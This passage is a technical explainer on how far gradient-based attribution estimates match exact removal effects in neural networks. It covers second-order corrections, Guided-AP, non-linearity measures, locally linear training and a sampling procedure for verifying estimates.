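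The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70. This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. Given the results at 0.3, replacing each score with "flagged" or "not flagged" would give an AUC of 0.79, so if the figures describe the same sample, the finer differences between scores made the ranking worse.

Zhang and Wang also report AUCs above 0.97 for the upper three quarters of components, whether sorted by size of displacement or by size of measured effect. These values are compatible with the overall AUC of 0.70 if most of the ranking errors involve the lowest quarter, where effects are tiny and a relative error of 50% may not matter in practice. A user can set aside components with small displacements in advance, but sorting by measured effect requires the exact test that the score was supposed to replace.

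The share of flagged components is also uncertain. In a separate analysis of Pythia-410M, only 7% of components exceeded the same threshold, perhaps because that analysis covered different types of component. Anyone using the score should therefore choose a threshold by comparing scores with exact measurements on their own network.

For ReLU networks, the score can miss bad estimates. In the ReLU(x − 1) example, the score is zero even though the estimate is too large by half. Most recent language models use smooth units, so the score suits them better than it does older image classifiers.

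### Second-order and multi-step corrections

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to correct the estimate, but curvature at one point can show that an estimate is unsafe without providing enough information to correct it. In the sigmoid example, the correction raises the predicted drop from 0.106 to 0.412, still less than half the true drop of 0.863. The correction is even less accurate in deeper saturation, such as when z falls from 10 to −2. The reliability score is then 6, which again correctly indicates that the estimate is unsafe, but the corrected estimate is 0.004 and the true drop is 0.881.

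L4H11, the GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th, has a score of 1.32. The correction raises its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, which is still below the measured 0.765. This moves the head up to 12th place, high enough that it would be included in a list of 20 heads for exact testing.

The multi-step version divides the path into equal steps and makes a new second-order estimate at the start of each. The table shows the errors for the five heads with the largest measured effects, on some of Zhang and Wang's tasks.

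| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |

In the last row, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to displacements so large that the third- and higher-order terms outweighed the second-order term and the correction overshot. Five steps brought the error slightly below its original value.

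A correction can overshoot on the sigmoid. With two steps, the second starts at z = 1, where the curve gets steeper as z falls. The correction extends this steepening to z = −2, but the curve flattens once z falls below 0. The total predicted drop is therefore 1.128, which is more than the starting probability.

| Method | Predicted drop in probability |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.106 |
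| One second-order step | 0.412 |
| Two second-order steps | 1.128 |
| Six second-order steps | 0.880 |
| Slope averaged over the midpoints of six steps | 0.867 |
| Exact removal effect | 0.863 |

Averaging the slope at the midpoints gets closer to the exact value than six second-order steps do, with half as many backward passes and no second derivatives. The advantage extends beyond the sigmoid, because with the same number of steps, the midpoint average has a quarter of the second-order method's worst-case error.

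Zhang and Wang compared five second-order steps with a gradient averaged over ten points, which takes the same number of backward passes. The two were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order steps did better on the other two by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, so the case for using second derivatives instead of more gradients is weak.

For neurons, starting the estimate from the neuron's output works better than starting from its input and adding a second-order correction. In Pythia-410M, the correction reduces the median error of input estimates from 35% to 12%, which is still three times the error of uncorrected output estimates. Kramár and colleagues use the output for this reason.

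### When a correction is worth its cost

A single forward pass measures the effect of one removal exactly. A second-order correction for the same removal takes a forward pass and two backward passes, and each backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. It therefore makes no sense to correct the estimate for one component separately, whether with one step or five, when the exact test is available.

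Measuring every head in Llama-3.1-8B exactly should take about 20 hours per task on one graphics processor, which weakens one of Zhang and Wang's arguments for their method. They describe averaging the gradient over ten points for each head as infeasible for this model because it would take about 25 days. That averaging needs ten forward and ten backward passes per head, about 30 times as much computation as the single forward pass needed to measure a head exactly. Their single-step corrections at this scale took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours.

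A correction could still save time if one calculation served all components at once. Zhang and Wang describe a method that moves all the activations together, computes one second-order product and assigns each component its share. But that share includes the component's interactions with all the others. In the study-room model, S = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, removing the desk alone has an effect of 2, which the first-order estimate matches exactly. The desk's share of the joint second-order term is also 2, half of its interactions with the lamp and the book, so subtracting it changes the estimate from 2 to 0.

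These interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B and found that the combined size of a typical head's interactions was 77 times its own curvature. They average over random combinations of signs so that the interactions cancel on average, but the estimate is so noisy that it may need many products. The good accuracy in Zhang and Wang's table probably comes from separate calculations for each head, which would also explain why the corrections for Llama took hours.

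Zhang and colleagues found that one second-order product on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 exact measurements run in batches. They also compared several methods on the 14,336 neurons of a layer in Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the results for the names task, with total absolute error given as a share of total absolute effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimates only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
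| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One second-order step for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Four second-order steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Gradient averaged over four points for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| Exact measurement of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with four steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly.

Second derivatives may be worth computing to predict the effect of joint removals. 100 regions form 4,950 pairs, and 100 second-order products contain the interaction terms for all of them. At the rate measured on Qwen3-8B, computing these products would take about as long as 1,500 exact runs, less than a third of the time needed to test every pair. The predictions would still leave out higher-order terms, so the pairs with the largest predicted interactions would need an exact test.

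### Guided-AP

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues published Guided-AP, a method that corrects estimates with a few exact measurements. It needs no second derivatives.

The single-prompt version ranks all the neurons in a layer by the size of their estimates and divides them into eight equal groups. It measures eight neurons from each group, 64 in total, and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. The remaining 192 of the 256 measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates. The method uses the median because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are −0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.4, the median is 0.003 but the mean is 0.081, and adding the mean would make the estimates worse for most neurons.

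On Gemma-2-9B, this approach lowered the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with spending the same time on exact measurements of the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the last step of the Gemma runs with higher numerical precision, the improvement fell to between 10% and 23%, so rounding errors account for some of the original improvement.

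Applying the same correction to every neuron works only if the errors on that prompt tend to have the same sign and cluster around one value. The correction mostly improves estimates of small effects. On Gemma, both Guided-AP and plain verification found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction is therefore more useful for getting a usable value for every neuron than for listing the most important ones, where it adds little.

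Another version corrects the average effect of each attention head over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on one set of prompts and calculated each measured head's average error. They then added this error to the head's average estimate on new prompts, where they made no exact measurements. For factual statements, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected estimates. That is an easier baseline than the one used for the single-prompt version.

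The large improvement was limited to the factual task. The correction raised the error by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B and had no clear benefit for subject-verb agreement on either model. Adding an average error improves an estimate only if that average has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues measured heads on prompts where the heads' estimates were large. The errors there may not be typical of other prompts, which probably explains why the correction failed on the names task.

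The initial measurements are also worth the computation only when an analysis covers enough prompts. For analyses of 100 prompts, exactly measuring the effects with the largest estimates did better in every setting with the same total computation. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would save enough computation to offset the initial measurements after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

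### Measuring non-linearity along the path

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) has a different way to describe the path, developed for models of tabular data. A forward marginal effect is the exact change in a prediction when one or more features change by a chosen amount. If that change takes the features to their baselines, it is the removal effect with the opposite sign. The paper recommends reporting a non-linearity measure alongside it:

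non-linearity measure = 1 − (squared deviation from the straight line between the endpoints) ÷ (squared deviation from the average prediction)

Both deviations are totals over the whole path. A value of 1 means that the prediction changes in a perfectly straight line. At zero or below, the straight line describes the path no better than a constant would, and the paper treats the effect as non-linear.

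For the sigmoid between z = −2 and z = 4, the measure is 0.82, which suggests a fairly linear path, yet the first-order estimate is too small by a factor of eight. The measure uses the straight line between the two endpoints, which already includes the exact removal effect, while the gradient gives the tangent at one end. Replacing the line with that tangent lowers the measure to −0.74, correctly indicating that the gradient estimates the removal effect poorly.

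The original measure is still useful for its intended purpose, showing whether half the change in a feature would have about half the effect. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* also suggests reversing the calculation to find the largest change that keeps the measure above, say, 0.9. A doctor could use this to find the range of age and weight over which a patient's predicted risk is roughly linear. Both calculations need several predictions along the path, including one at the endpoint, so they describe a removal already done.

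### Training networks to be more linear

Developers can make the gradient more predictive during training. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) add a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the actual change in the loss when the input changes and the change that the gradient predicts. The penalty is meant to help the network resist adversarial attacks. If the gradient is small and its prediction error is small throughout a neighbourhood, no change to the input there can raise the loss by much.

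*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports an experiment on 10,000 ImageNet photographs in which two forms of robust training reduced the local linearity error by a factor of roughly 100 to 200 on a typical image. One penalised large gradients and the other trained the network on adversarial examples. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 84% to 78% and 77%.

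*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) presents a method for piecewise linear networks that finds a region around an input where the derivative is provably constant, then trains the network to enlarge that region. If the region contained the whole path from the input to the baseline, the first-order estimate would be exact.

These methods are good evidence that gradients can become more predictive for small perturbations, but a grey patch is a much larger change. If an attack changes each pixel by 0.02 and the patch changes it by 0.5, the patch's change is 25 times as large and a second-order error is 625 times as large. The improvement may therefore not carry over to occlusion, and the developer would have to test this directly. Like retraining on masked images, these methods also do not help with a network already in service.

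### A procedure for using the estimate

Exact tests on a small fraction of the regions can show whether the estimates for the rest are good enough. Suppose a developer wants to find every square in a photograph whose removal changes the "dog" logit by at least 1. Agarwal and Nguyen's patch size and step size give 4,356 squares.

1. If testing every region is affordable, as it usually is for a short text, do that and skip the gradient.
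2. Otherwise, fix the score, the regions and the baseline, and set an error tolerance in units of the score. Here the tolerance is 0.5.
3. Compute the first-order estimate for all the regions from one backward pass.
4. Run the removal test on every region with an estimate of at least 0.5, positive or negative.
5. Run it on a random sample of the remaining regions too, and compare the results with their estimates.
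6. If the errors in the sample stay within the tolerance, use the measured effects where they exist and the estimates elsewhere. If they do not, measure the remaining regions as well.

The cut-off in step 4 follows from the tolerance. If an estimate is below 0.5 in size and its error is at most 0.5, the true effect is below 1 in size. A larger tolerance would require a lower cut-off, so more estimates would need exact tests.

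Kramár and colleagues point out that testing the largest estimates exposes false positives but not false negatives. If the score is saturated, a dog's ear could have an estimate of zero even though removing it would change the score by 2. Testing only the top of the ranking would miss it.

The errors of the largest estimates also don't reliably predict the errors of the others. Zhang and colleagues shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the median error of the largest ones, instead of using a representative sample. This increased the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the names task in Gemma-2-9B.

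The maximum share of large errors that could plausibly go undetected depends on the sample size. Suppose that 40 squares pass the cut-off, leaving 4,316. If 1% of these have errors above the tolerance, a random sample of 299 has a 5% chance of missing all of them. Finding no such errors in the sample therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the 4,316 estimates have them. Testing the sample and the 40 squares takes 339 removal runs, about 8% of the full number.

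One per cent of 4,316 is 43 squares, so the sample cannot guarantee that the developer has found every large error. Overlap between squares makes it easier to detect errors that extend across neighbouring positions. Away from the edges, moving a square by up to 9 pixels in each direction gives 49 positions that each share at least nearly half of its area. If hiding an important object produces large errors at all 49, a sample of 299 has about a 97% chance of including at least one. A region that overlaps no others would have only a 7% chance of being sampled.

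For components inside a network, Kramár and colleagues get more information from each run by patching random subsets of the lower-ranked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effects the ranking may have missed. The method assumes that effects roughly add up. It suits photographs less well, because covering many random regions at once produces heavily masked images, which classifiers tend to label as puzzles.

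When the errors in the sample exceed the tolerance, the developer may still be able to correct the estimates without measuring everything. If the errors cluster around one value, the developer can add their median to the untested estimates, as in Guided-AP, and check the result on a new random sample. If the errors are scattered, or if the new sample also fails, only removal will give reliable values. If the full test takes too long, the developer can use a wider step between squares, which gives a coarser map but one where every value is still a measured effect.
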